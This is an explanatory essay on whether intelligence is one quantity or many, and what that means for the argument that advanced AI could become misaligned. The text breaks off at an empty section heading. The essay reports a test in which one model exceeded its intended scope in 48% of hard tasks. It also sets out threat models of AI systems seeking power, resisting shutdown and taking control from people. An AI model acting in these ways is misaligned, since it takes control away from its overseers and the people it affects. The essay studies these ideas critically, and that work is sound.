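# Is There a Wrong Type of Intelligence? Narrow Optimisation, General Capability and the Argument for AI Misalignment

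## What is the question, and why does it matter for AI risk?

In research on artificial intelligence (AI), "intelligence" usually means the ability to solve problems or reach goals. Researchers disagree about whether that ability is a single quantity or a bundle of separate skills. The disagreement matters outside psychology because a well-known argument for danger from advanced AI moves from machines becoming more intelligent to machines pursuing goals that conflict with human values. The strength of that argument depends partly on what it means for a machine to become more intelligent.

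Chess programs such as Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero, for example, beat every human player and do nothing else. Bhaskar, Cheng and Chen (2026) call such programs "silent experts" in *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves*. The Leela network in their study takes in the 64 squares of a board and returns a preference among the legal moves, along with the estimated chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Even without search (calculating ahead through lines of play), it is rated 2987 on the scale of the chess website Lichess, where the median grandmaster is rated 2730.

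General language models, by contrast, can do many kinds of task but play chess at the level of strong amateurs. OpenAI describes GPT-6 Astra filling in online forms, updating customer records, arranging a calendar and doing research on the web. Bhaskar and colleagues put the chess ratings of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 2071 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro at 2201. Sol is 916 points below the Leela network, which predicts that it would score about one point in every 200 games against Leela. Sol and Gemini are still much better than the first ChatGPT, which in late 2022 blundered constantly and attempted illegal moves, as The Spectator's chess column recalled. Newer models are not obviously stronger. The leaderboard *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating* lists GPT-6 Astra at about 1996 after 61 games and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at about 1867 after only 11.

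The chess program is better at chess, but the language model can do far more of the jobs a person could usefully hand over. Because neither does at least as well as the other at every task, which one is more intelligent overall depends on which tasks a judge counts and how heavily. The same difficulty arises when comparing language models. Willison (2026) quotes the testing firm Artificial Analysis, whose Intelligence Index placed GPT-6 Astra five points below Claude Fable 5.1 and level with GPT-5.6 Sol. On the firm's index for coding agents, Astra beat Sol by two points and matched Claude Fable 5 at less than half the cost per task.

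Joining a chess program to a language model does not remove the difficulty. Bhaskar and colleagues connected the Leela network to a small language model and trained the pair, called QUEEN, to choose a move and explain it. QUEEN reached a rating of 2697. When they removed the network from an early version and described the board in words instead, the language model lost all 32 of its games. QUEEN's explanations were also weaker than its moves. GPT-5.6 Sol gave them 2.76 out of 5 for sound use of chess concepts and gave its own explanations 3.61, though a model grading its own work may be biased.

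### Basic terms

Narrow intelligence is high ability in one task or a small family of tasks, with little or none outside it. General intelligence is ability across a broad range of tasks and environments. This definition leaves open whether the breadth comes from one underlying capacity or many separate skills, which is a large part of the dispute. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) could still class every AI system of its day as narrow, from Atari players to self-driving cars. Current language models no longer fit that description, since their abilities are broad but uneven, which the definition of general intelligence allows.

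Instrumental intelligence is the ability to find effective means to whatever goal a system has. The philosopher Nick Bostrom supplied much of the vocabulary in this field, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, uses the bare word "intelligence" in roughly this sense, for skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends. Decision theory has a standard way of writing it down. An agent should choose the action $a$ with the highest expected utility,

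$$EU(a)=\sum_{o} p(o\mid a)\,u(o),$$

where $p(o\mid a)$ is the probability of outcome $o$ if the agent does $a$, and $u(o)$ is how much the agent values that outcome. Instrumental intelligence consists in estimating the probabilities well and finding the good actions. The values $u$ come from somewhere else. As Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, points out, maximising expected utility is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes whatever.

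An optimiser is a system that searches for actions or plans that score highly on some objective. The chess engine Stockfish, for example, explores sequences of moves, scores the resulting positions and picks the best line. An agent, in Tarsney's rough definition, has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. Stockfish doesn't meet this definition because it deals only with positions on a chessboard. A language model that only answers questions arguably doesn't meet it either. But developers can place the model inside a program that takes an objective from a user, gets a plan from the model, carries out the plan and revises it based on feedback. The combined system behaves like an agent.

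A system pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. Training can turn an instrumental goal into a final one. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes an experiment in which an agent trained to open chests with keys came to pursue keys for their own sake. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

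Misalignment is a mismatch between the goals a system pursues and those its makers or users intended. Thorstad notes that some writers locate it in an agent's goals and others in its behaviour. The choice affects what counts as evidence, because tests observe behaviour. OpenAI gave models hard or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their intended scope. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. These figures measure unintended behaviour but don't show what goal, if any, the model was pursuing. Misalignment can also be too slight to worry about, as in Thorstad's example of a system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea.

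In his 2014 book, Bostrom defines superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of ...". Müller and Cannon (2021) quote this definition in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*. It concerns only performance, so a system of any design could qualify, conscious or not. A chess program does not qualify, however well it plays, because it performs well in only one domain.

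### The classic argument

The statistician I. J. Good gave an early and much-quoted version of the argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine far better than the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one such activity, the machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever had to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Yet his abstract opens with the claim that human survival depends on building the machine early.

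The proviso about docility raises the question of what the machine would want, which Bostrom addressed with two theses. His orthogonality thesis treats intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes", meaning that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. His examples of such goals include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and maximising the number of paperclips. He allowed some exceptions. A very simple system may lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

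In a footnote, Bostrom limits the thesis to logical possibility and adds that it does not imply any particular goal is easy to install, but readers often take it for something stronger. The forum post *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* separates three claims that people run together: that an unfriendly superintelligence is possible in theory, that there is a substantial chance of one, and that intelligence and motivation are statistically unrelated. Bostrom's case supports the first claim and gives almost no information about the other two. The confusion comes at least partly from the word "orthogonal", which many people read as "uncorrelated". In the post's small informal poll, 14 of 16 respondents took the thesis to mean that there is little or no relationship between intelligence and goals, although most respondents to a reworded poll chose the reading that claims only possibility.

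Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, is that some intermediate goals would help an agent achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists staying in operation, keeping one's final goals unchanged, becoming more intelligent, improving technology and acquiring resources. Even an agent with a modest final goal, such as making exactly 32 paperclips, could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, as long as it had no better use for its time.

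With Good's machine and Bostrom's theses in place, the argument runs as follows.

1. People can build a machine that surpasses them in virtually all fields. AI research is one of those fields, so the machine can improve on its own design.
2. When two parties want different things, the more intelligent one usually gets its way, so people could not count on stopping or correcting the machine.
3. High intelligence does not guarantee humane final goals, and the makers cannot be confident, before they deploy the machine, that they gave it the goals they meant to.
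4. Under most of the final goals it might have, the machine would do better with more resources and less interference.
5. The machine may therefore take control away from people, even if its final goal has nothing to do with them.

The makers' lack of confidence is a separate premise that does not follow from orthogonality. Tarsney calls this premise alignment difficulty and doubts that anyone yet knows whether it is true.

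Thorstad objects to inferring what an agent will do from what would help it. Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. He adds that the conclusion requires agents that pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, which is a far stronger claim than that they would like some power. Tarsney is more sympathetic. He represents ignorance about an agent's goals by drawing its utility function at random, and finds "an element of truth" in the claim that power is useful for most goals. He also proves that in many situations nobody can rank an agent's options by power without knowing something about its final goals. The claim is more useful for predicting what an agent will do when the agent has a good chance of near-absolute power, which is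 the case people worry about.

### What the argument assumes about intelligence

Good's explosion requires that intelligence can keep growing, without limit or at least far past the human level. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky identifies the key issue as the return on cognitive reinvestment, which is roughly how much intelligence a system gains by using the intelligence it has to improve itself. If each round of redesign brought half the gain of the previous round, the total gain would never exceed twice the first, and growth would level off. Everitt and colleagues collect further objections from the computer scientist Toby Walsh. Growth that looks exponential on one measure of intelligence may look ordinary on another, and a dog that thought a thousand times faster would still lose at chess to any decent player. Bostrom replies that a machine thinking a million times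 faster than a person could do more than a millennium of mental work in a day. That is alarming if the machine can already do the work, but it does not answer Walsh's point about the dog, which would need to think better as well as faster.

The argument also treats intelligence as a source of power. Everitt and colleagues adopt Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and infer that more intelligence brings more control over whatever affects those goals. The inference follows almost directly from the definition, but it fails for narrow skill. Stockfish wins at chess but cannot stop anyone from closing the program. Everitt and colleagues also report Eric Drexler's view that AI tools could automate AI research and reach superhuman ability without any goal-directed agent. Bostrom and others answer that people will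 want to make tools more general because more general tools are more useful. Joe Carlsmith's version of the risk argument, which Thorstad sets out, avoids some of these problems by leaving out an intelligence explosion. It refers to "relevantly powerful and agentic" systems and strong incentives to build them.

Finally, the argument requires intelligence to be independent of goals. Bostrom secures this largely by defining intelligence as skill at finding means, which can serve any end. *Orthogonality Analysis and Metaethics*, a defence of the orthogonality thesis, suggests replacing the word "intelligence" with "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality" because "intelligence" has too many connotations. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation, arguing that evolved intelligence is "inherently value-laden" because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to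 survive and flourish. Bostrom had anticipated something like this for living things, including aliens, but held that an artificial mind need not share any of the motives that evolution produces. Müller and Cannon object that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses, meaning general intelligence in the prediction of loss of control and instrumental intelligence in the separation of ability from goals.

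### "The wrong type of intelligence"

Many of these worries could be described as worries that a machine might have the "wrong type of intelligence". The phrase is not an established technical term. It could mean at least four things, not all of which would count as types of intelligence.

- It could mean ability without reflection on goals, as in a system that finds excellent means to an end and never considers whether the end is worth having.
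- It could refer to an unfamiliar capability profile, a pattern of strengths and weaknesses that no human being shows, such as fluent commentary on a chess opening followed by an illegal move.
- For someone worried mainly about autonomy, it might mean ability joined to independent action, where the danger begins once a capable system can carry out plans without waiting for a person.
- Or it could mean ability joined to a bad goal, in which case the fault lies with the goal and the intelligence may be perfectly ordinary.

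## Can intelligence be defined as a single quantity?

Good's intelligence explosion, like any forecast of ever more intelligent machines, is easiest to state if intelligence is a number. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to define such a number in *Universal Intelligence* (2007). They gathered definitions from psychologists and AI researchers, distilled them into "the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", and turned that phrase into a formula. Everitt and colleagues later adopted the verbal definition.

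### Universal intelligence

In their framework, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward, the agent responds with an action, and the cycle repeats. One of their examples is a game in which a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads and keeps the coins after a correct guess. If the coins are fair, the best policy is to always guess one head, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent will eventually notice and change its guess. Because the rewards define the goal, changing the goal means changing the environment.

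An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in every environment, weighted and added up:

$$\Upsilon(\pi)=\sum_{\mu\in E}2^{-K(\mu)}\,V^{\pi}_{\mu}.$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent, a rule for choosing the next action given everything that has happened so far. $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1, and $\mu$ is one of them. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the agent's expected total reward in $\mu$, a number between 0 and 1.

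The remaining term, $2^{-K(\mu)}$, is the environment's weight, where $K(\mu)$ is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no description much shorter than itself. Each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

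Some such weighting is unavoidable, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter justify theirs by Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone says 10. The polynomial $2k^4-20k^3+70k^2-98k+48$ also fits the first four terms and gives 58 as the fifth, but 58 would be marked wrong on an intelligence test. When simpler environments get more weight, agents that expect simple patterns do well on average. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the attempt to tie intelligence to decisions across many environments but rejects Occam's razor as the basis for the formula.

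Legg and Hutter's measure distinguishes narrow from general intelligence. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very high expected reward in the chess environment, but its total score is very low because chess is complex enough to have a small weight and Deep Blue does badly everywhere else. Legg and Hutter place it below a crude learner that only keeps a table of which action has earned the most reward after each observation, because that learner can exploit simple regularities almost anywhere. They are less sure how people would rank, since much of the human brain deals with information from human sense organs, and they accept that some learning algorithms might outscore us.

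Nobody can compute an agent's exact score, because no program can work out $K$ in general. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, accept that this makes a practical test hard to build. It doesn't invalidate the definition, which Legg and Hutter compare to the definition of randomness. Mathematicians can define randomness exactly even though no finite set of tests can establish that a sequence is random.

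### The choice of reference machine

A more serious problem is that the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. The definition of $K$ therefore fixes a reference machine, an idealised computer that can run any program. Suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 1, 2 and 3 bits on the chosen machine, and two agents with the following expected rewards.

| Environment | Complexity $K$ | Weight $2^{-K}$ | Agent A | Agent B |
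|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.125 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

Agent A scores $0.5\times0.9+0.25\times0.2+0.125\times0.2=0.525$, and agent B scores $0.15+0.2+0.1=0.45$, so A is more intelligent. On another reference machine, environment 3 could have the one-bit program and environment 1 could have the three-bit program. A's score then falls to 0.2625 and B's rises to 0.6375, so B is now ahead, although both agents behave exactly as before.

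The usual defence is the invariance theorem. Any universal machine can simulate any other with a translation program of fixed length, so changing machines changes every complexity by at most a constant number of bits, $c$. But complexity appears in the formula as an exponent, so a shift of $c$ bits can multiply or divide an environment's weight by $2^c$, even if the environment's shortest program is a million bits long. The theorem therefore limits how far a score can move but does not guarantee that the ranking stays the same. In the example, $c$ is 2, and the resulting factor of four was enough to put B ahead of A. Ten bits would allow a factor of more than a thousand.

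Legg and Hutter conceded in 2007 that a change of reference machine could alter the relative intelligence of agents, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents if the machines were simple. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) found that the effect could be as large as the entire scale. They studied AIXI, a theoretical agent that gives every computable environment a starting probability based on its complexity, updates those probabilities as it observes, and takes the action with the highest expected reward. No real computer could run AIXI, but it has the highest possible universal intelligence when the measure uses the same reference machine as the agent.

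Their construction starts from any computable policy, however foolish. They design a reference machine that gives a large weight to one particular environment. While the agent follows the policy, this environment behaves like the ordinary mixture of all environments. After the first deviation, it gives no reward ever again. An AIXI built on that machine follows the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns whether the threat is real, because it could only find out by deviating. If the policy correctly predicts every third bit of a sequence and no others, AIXI gets a third of the bits right, while random guessing would get about half.

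It follows that an AIXI with an unlucky reference machine can score arbitrarily close to the minimum on someone else's version of the measure. Any computable policy, including doing nothing, can also score arbitrarily close to the maximum on some version. Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Prediction alone avoids this problem because a predictor sees the next symbol whatever it guessed, whereas an agent learns only about the actions it tries. Experience therefore corrects a predictor's bad starting point, and changing the machine adds only a constant number of errors.

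Defenders can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. The result does not show that sensible machines give conflicting ratings of ordinary agents. But someone still has to decide which machines are sensible. Markus Müller tried to derive a preferred distribution over machines from how easily they simulate one another, and proved that no such distribution exists. Another suggestion is to accept only machines with a short translation to and from a trusted one, but that leaves open which machine to trust. Universal intelligence is therefore a single quantity only after someone makes a choice that the mathematics does not determine.

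### No free lunch

Some critics have gone further and argued that a generally intelligent agent is impossible. They rely on the no-free-lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published for optimisation in 1997. *No-Free-Lunch Theorems in the continuum* (2014) restates the theorem as the result that all search algorithms perform equally well when their performance is averaged evenly over all functions from one finite set to another.

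An example with two boxes shows why. Each box either holds a coin or is empty, so there are four possible fillings: no coins, a coin only on the left, a coin only on the right, or a coin in both. One searcher opens the left box first and another opens the right box first. Each finds a coin on the first attempt in two of the four fillings, and each has seen everything after two attempts. A searcher also can't use the contents of the first box to predict the second, because half of the fillings with a coin on the left also have one on the right. The theorem extends this result to any finite number of boxes and any strategy, provided, as *Evolutionary Automata and Deep Evolutionary Computation* (2024) notes, that no searcher reopens a box.

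Now suppose that a coin never appears on the right alone, and that the other three fillings are equally likely. The searcher who starts on the left succeeds at once in two cases out of three, and the one who starts on the right in only one. In *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, Igel and Toussaint give the exact condition for a tie when all the problems in a set are equally likely: shuffling the contents of the boxes must always produce a filling that is also in the set. Ruling out the right-hand coin breaks this condition, because swapping the contents of the boxes turns "left only" into "right only". Igel and Toussaint add that the classes of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy the condition.

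Real problems have structure. *Computational reach of machine learning models is independent of untrained quantum resources* (2023) gives the example of smoothness. If nearby solutions tend to have similar quality, an algorithm that moves downhill finds low points better than one that climbs. Legg and Hutter similarly reply to the theorem that their measure does not weight all environments equally. The objection does establish that no ability is general over every conceivable problem, but I think it does not show that general ability is impossible. A good learner must start with assumptions that suit the problems it will meet.

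### Skill and the learning of skills

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet treats that dependence on assumptions as a reason to give up on a universal scale. He compares general intelligence to physical fitness. People who run well also tend to swim and jump well, so a battery of athletic tests would reveal a general fitness factor. Mental test scores show a similar pattern. But even a very fit person would be helpless on the surface of Venus, and Chollet argues that human thinking is specialised in the same way. People are good at finding a short route through a small set of points on a map, but when asked to find the longest route, they do worse than one of the simplest possible rules of thumb.

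Chollet also separates intelligence from skill. A developer can buy skill at a known task by building in the solution or by supplying enormous amounts of practice. OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2, trained on 45,000 years of play. Within days of its public release, players who were not champions had found ways to beat it reliably. Chollet therefore defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills, over some chosen range of tasks. In slightly simplified notation, his formula is

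$$I=\underset{T}{\mathrm{Avg}}\left[\omega_T\,\theta_T\sum_{C}P_C\,\frac{GD}{P+E}\right].$$

For each task $T$, $\theta_T$ is the level of skill that counts as solving it and $\omega_T$ is the value the judge places on solving it. The sum runs over the courses of training $C$ that lead the system to a solution, each weighted by its probability $P_C$. $GD$ is generalisation difficulty, a number between 0 and 1 that is high when success in the test requires something very different from what worked in training. The denominator adds the system's priors $P$, the relevant information it started with, to its experience $E$, the relevant new information it received during training.

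Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. One needs experience of 0.3, which gives a ratio of $0.6/0.4=1.5$. The other needs experience of 0.7, which gives $0.6/0.8=0.75$. Despite their equal skill, the first system counts as twice as intelligent on this task.

Legg and Hutter would disagree with that verdict if the two systems went on to perform equally well in every environment. Their measure favours fast learning, since slow learners miss rewards, but it ignores how much knowledge an agent started with. They say that an impossibly large table of ready-made answers would count as intelligent if it worked across a wide range of environments. On Chollet's definition, such a table consists almost entirely of priors and deserves almost no credit. Chollet disagrees with Legg and Hutter about what to measure,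 and no choice of weights would resolve that.

Chollet's formula also needs weights, $\omega_T$, whose values he calls subjective. He proposes using the range of tasks that matter to people and says that his definition is not the "one true" one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the "sprawling intuitive notion" of intelligence reduces to efficient learning. Chollet's ARC-AGI benchmarks use abstract puzzles meant to be easy for people and hard to solve from memory. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the benchmarks may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle instead of general intelligence.

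### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from results. Take everything that could have happened, rank it by the agent's own preferences, and find the fraction of outcomes at least as good as the one the agent achieved. If $\Omega$ is the set of possible outcomes and $o$ is the actual one, the agent's optimisation power in bits is

$$OP=-\log_2\frac{|\{x\in\Omega : x \text{ is at least as good as } o\}|}{|\Omega|}.$$

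An agent that hits a one-in-a-million target has exerted about 20 bits of optimisation power. This measure fits instrumental intelligence well because it works for any preferences. Yudkowsky, however, defines intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization" rather than as the number of bits in a single domain. His definition also accounts for the resources an agent uses and the variety of problems it can handle.

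Readers who commented on the post gave cases where the number of bits of optimisation does not match intelligence. A village idiot who learns the password to an enormous abandoned bank account can achieve far more than Einstein, without becoming any cleverer. A brilliant machine with no connection to the outside world can achieve nothing. Another reader compared two tasks, each requiring ten million bits of output. In the first, every bit must be the same, so only two outputs qualify (all ones or all zeros) and success represents 9,999,999 bits of optimisation. In the second, the output must be a music file that sounds nice. Far more outputs qualify, so success represents fewer bits, even though composing a song is much harder than the first task, which a few lines of code can solve.

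Yudkowsky answered that the first task seems easy only to someone who can already see the short program that solves it. A searcher trying outputs at random would find it the harder target. He thus defends the measure as a description of how small a target is, but concedes that it does not measure how difficult a task is for a particular mind.

Counting outcomes raises the same problem as choosing a reference machine. If a coin can land heads or tails, forcing heads takes one bit. If an observer distinguishes three ways of landing tails and counts all four outcomes equally, forcing heads takes two bits. One of the readers proposed settling such questions by weighting outcomes according to their simplicity on a simple reference machine, but this brings back the difficulty that Leike and Hutter found.

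### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel say they think the search for one scale is a mistake. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, which is close to Legg and Hutter's starting definition, but they draw the opposite conclusion from it. There are a great many possible goals and environments, and no one has a non-arbitrary way to sort them into types and decide how much each type should count. Someone could build a Model X that gives a system an intelligence of 3.56, but an equally plausible Model Y will always give a very different result.

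If there were an underlying general ability, performance on almost any broad set of tasks would reveal it, which would answer part of this objection. Chilson and Schwitzgebel doubt that one exists. They argue that vision takes a great deal of intelligence, but that it is not clear that vision and verbal puzzle-solving belong to one capacity. How strongly abilities vary together has to be measured. Even a strong correlation among people would not guarantee the same pattern in machines, so Chilson and Schwitzgebel do not accept a language model's high IQ score as evidence of broad ability.

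Chilson and Schwitzgebel call the human pattern of strengths and weaknesses "familiar intelligence" and the pattern they expect from AI "strange intelligence". Familiarity means similarity to humans, so it comes in degrees. A dog's intelligence is more familiar than an octopus's. A system can also give familiar, human-like answers by strange means. Their main example is image classifiers. Researchers can alter a picture in ways that no person would notice and make a classifier mislabel it. Later experiments found that the classifiers were responding consistently to real features of the data that people cannot see, although many critics had taken the errors as proof that classifiers understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel compare such errors to optical illusions, which nobody treats as evidence that humans lack general intelligence.

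Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of "savant" systems, which far exceed people at some tasks and fall well short of them at others. Schneider put chatbots in this category and warned that anyone waiting for AI to become just like us before it surpasses us might be caught off guard, because a savant system need not pass through a human-like stage. Chilson and Schwitzgebel keep the idea but are uneasy about the word "savant", which recalls an old stereotype of autistic people.

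They also predict that savant-like systems are much likelier than a superintelligence that outperforms people at virtually everything, because machines and brains are built so differently. That difference is a good reason to expect a different profile of abilities, but it does not show that the weakest abilities will stay below the human level. A system's abilities could remain very uneven even if all of them exceeded ours.

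### Ranking without a single scale

That possibility points to a way of comparing minds that needs no weights. Say that one system dominates another if it does at least as well on every task in some set $T$ and better on at least one:

$$s_x(t)\ge s_y(t)\ \text{for every } t\in T,\quad\text{and}\quad s_x(t)>s_y(t)\ \text{for some } t\in T.$$

This gives a partial order, in which some pairs remain unranked. Suppose the earlier example also included an agent C, with expected rewards of 0.95, 0.85 and 0.85. C dominates both A and B. It scores about 0.79 with the original weights and 0.76 with the reversed ones, ahead of the others both times, and it would rank first under any positive weights. Model X and Model Y may give C different scores, but both must rank it first.

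So it can be meaningful to say that machines surpass people, even though intelligence has no natural scale. In *Life 3.0*, Tegmark defines human-level artificial general intelligence as the ability to do any cognitive task at least as well as humans, which is almost exactly the condition for dominance. Bostrom's definition of superintelligence comes close, but "virtually all domains" allows exceptions, and counting them requires some way of dividing ability into domains. A strange intelligence could meet either definition.

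Neither A nor B dominates the other, however, because A does better in environment 1 and B does better in the other two. A scores higher overall only if environment 1 has more than half of the total weight. People who agree that no single environment should count for that much can rank B first without agreeing on anything else, but someone who cares mainly about environment 1 will reasonably disagree. Similarly, neither the Leela chess network nor GPT-5.6 Sol dominates the other, so their ranking also depends on the weights. Dominance can fail to rank two language models too. GPT-6 Astra beats Sol on an index of coding ability, but if its slightly lower chess rating reflects a real difference, it does not dominate Sol on any set of tasks that includes chess.

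The set of tasks also has to be limited. Leike and Hutter proved that over all computable environments, no policy dominates any other. Wherever two policies first choose different actions, one environment gives endless reward for the first choice and none for the second, and another environment does the reverse. Bostrom's phrase "domains of interest" is therefore essential to his definition. It excludes artificial environments designed only to punish a particular agent, but it also makes superintelligence relative to what somebody finds interesting.

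Dominance can rank agent C above agent A, but it does not measure how much better C is. The forum post *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that most measurements of AI share this limitation. Someone who scores six out of ten on a maths test is probably better at maths than someone who scores four, but that does not make them 50% better. Chess is an exception, because ratings translate into odds of winning, and winning is most of what people mean by being good at chess. General ability has no comparable unit. The post's example is the time horizon published by the testing organisation METR, which expresses a model's ability as the length of the tasks it can complete. If capability were proportional to that number, the step from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

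A partial order can describe Good's intelligence explosion as a series of machines in which each one designs a successor that dominates it. But it cannot show whether the gains are growing or shrinking, because "half the gain of the previous round" has no meaning without a unit. Anyone who predicts that intelligence will grow exponentially or level off has to specify which ability they mean and how they would measure it.

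## Do abilities rise and fall together, in people and in AI models?

The choice of weights matters less when abilities rise and fall together. If people or models that do better at one task usually do better at the rest, most sensible weightings will rank them in nearly the same order, and a single score will lose little information. If the abilities are unrelated, a small change in the weights can reorder the list.

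Among people, abilities tend to go together. People with strong verbal skills, for example, also tend to have better spatial skills and better memories. In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that scores on very different mental tests were positively correlated, and he proposed a single underlying variable, general intelligence or *g*, to explain this. Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, put the average correlation across a wide range of mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50, where 1 means that two sets of scores lie on one rising line and 0 means that there is no such trend. Psychologists call it a positive manifold when every pair of tests in a set correlates positively. They have found one in many human cultures, and in orangutans, dogs and deer.

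### Extracting a general factor

To get a general factor from a table of correlations, researchers first rescale the scores on each test to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. They then look for the weighted sum of the tests that varies most from person to person. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise bigger weights alone would increase the variance. This sum is the first principal component, and its share of the total variance indicates how well a single number per person can summarise the scores on all the tests.

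The share is easy to work out when every pair of $K$ tests has the same correlation $r$. The best weights are then equal, at $1/\sqrt{K}$ each. Adding up the tests gives $K$ units of variance from the tests themselves and $K(K-1)r$ from the correlations between them. Dividing by $K$, because of the weights, leaves $1+(K-1)r$. The total variance in the table is $K$, so the first component explains

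$$\frac{1+(K-1)r}{K}$$

of it. Three tests that all correlate at 0.5 give $2/3$, or 67%. Thirty such tests give only 52%, although the abilities are no less related than before, and three completely unrelated tests still give 33%. A percentage therefore means little without the number of tests behind it.

Factor analysis, which is closely related to this method, models only what the tests share and leaves out whatever is specific to each test, including measurement error. In people, the general factor typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance in scores, according to Ilić and Gignac.

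The general factor describes differences within a group and does not measure how able the group is. A class of beginners can have as strong a general factor as a class of experts, and a single person does not have one. In AI, "general intelligence" usually refers to a level of performance, often the human level. A set of AI models could have a very strong general factor and still fall far below that level. The general factor could also be weak in a set of models that exceed people at everything.

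### One cause or many

Finding a general factor also does not establish that there is a general ability. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, distinguishes psychometric *g*, a statistical regularity, from psychological *g*, a single capacity that causes the regularity. The regularity is well established, because independently constructed sets of tests yield general factors that correlate with one another above 0.95, and *g* predicts educational attainment, performance at work and health. Spearman proposed "mental energy" as the cause, Arthur Jensen proposed processing speed or neural efficiency, and others point to a network linking the parietal and frontal regions of the brain.

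But the correlations don't require any such cause. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that they could arise simply because different tests draw on some of the same elements. Imagine a mind with 100 independent elements, each varying from person to person with a variance of 1, and suppose that a test score is the sum of 60 of them. If two tests draw their elements at random, they will share about 36, since 60% of the elements in the first test will also be in the second. Each score has a variance of 60. The covariance between the two scores comes only from the shared elements and is 36, so the correlation is

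$$r=\frac{36}{\sqrt{60\times 60}}=0.6.$$

In ten tests of this kind, the first component would explain 64% of the variance, even though the imagined mind has a hundred separate abilities and no general one. If each test drew on only 10 of those abilities, any two tests would share about one and correlate at 0.1. In Thomson's model, then, a strong general factor is a sign that each test uses a large part of the mind.

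Two later theories support a similar conclusion for different reasons. Process overlap theory holds that many different tests use the same limited set of processes, such as attention, as well as processes specific to each test. Mutualism holds that abilities help one another develop. For example, a child who reads well learns more words, and knowing more words makes reading easier, so the two skills become correlated even if they started out unrelated.

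All of these accounts can explain a positive manifold, so its existence is not evidence for one over another. They have different implications for what would happen if someone could improve one part of the mind. If there is a single general ability, improving it would raise every score at once. In Thomson's model, improving one element would slightly raise scores on the tests that use it and leave other scores unchanged. Under mutualism, the benefits would spread gradually to other abilities.

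Most psychologists who accept *g* also recognise more specific abilities. John Carroll's survey of factor-analytic studies arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with *g* at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems) and acquired knowledge below it, and narrow skills at the bottom. The current version has about 16 broad abilities. Howard Gardner went further in *Frames of Mind* (1983), arguing that people have multiple intelligences, which a single factor would obscure. A gifted musician who is poor at arithmetic is consistent with Carroll's hierarchy, because abilities with an average correlation of 0.5 can still differ widely within one person. The hierarchy would be wrong if human abilities were truly unrelated, but test results are evidence against Gardner on this point, at least for the abilities that standard tests measure.

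### Language models as test-takers

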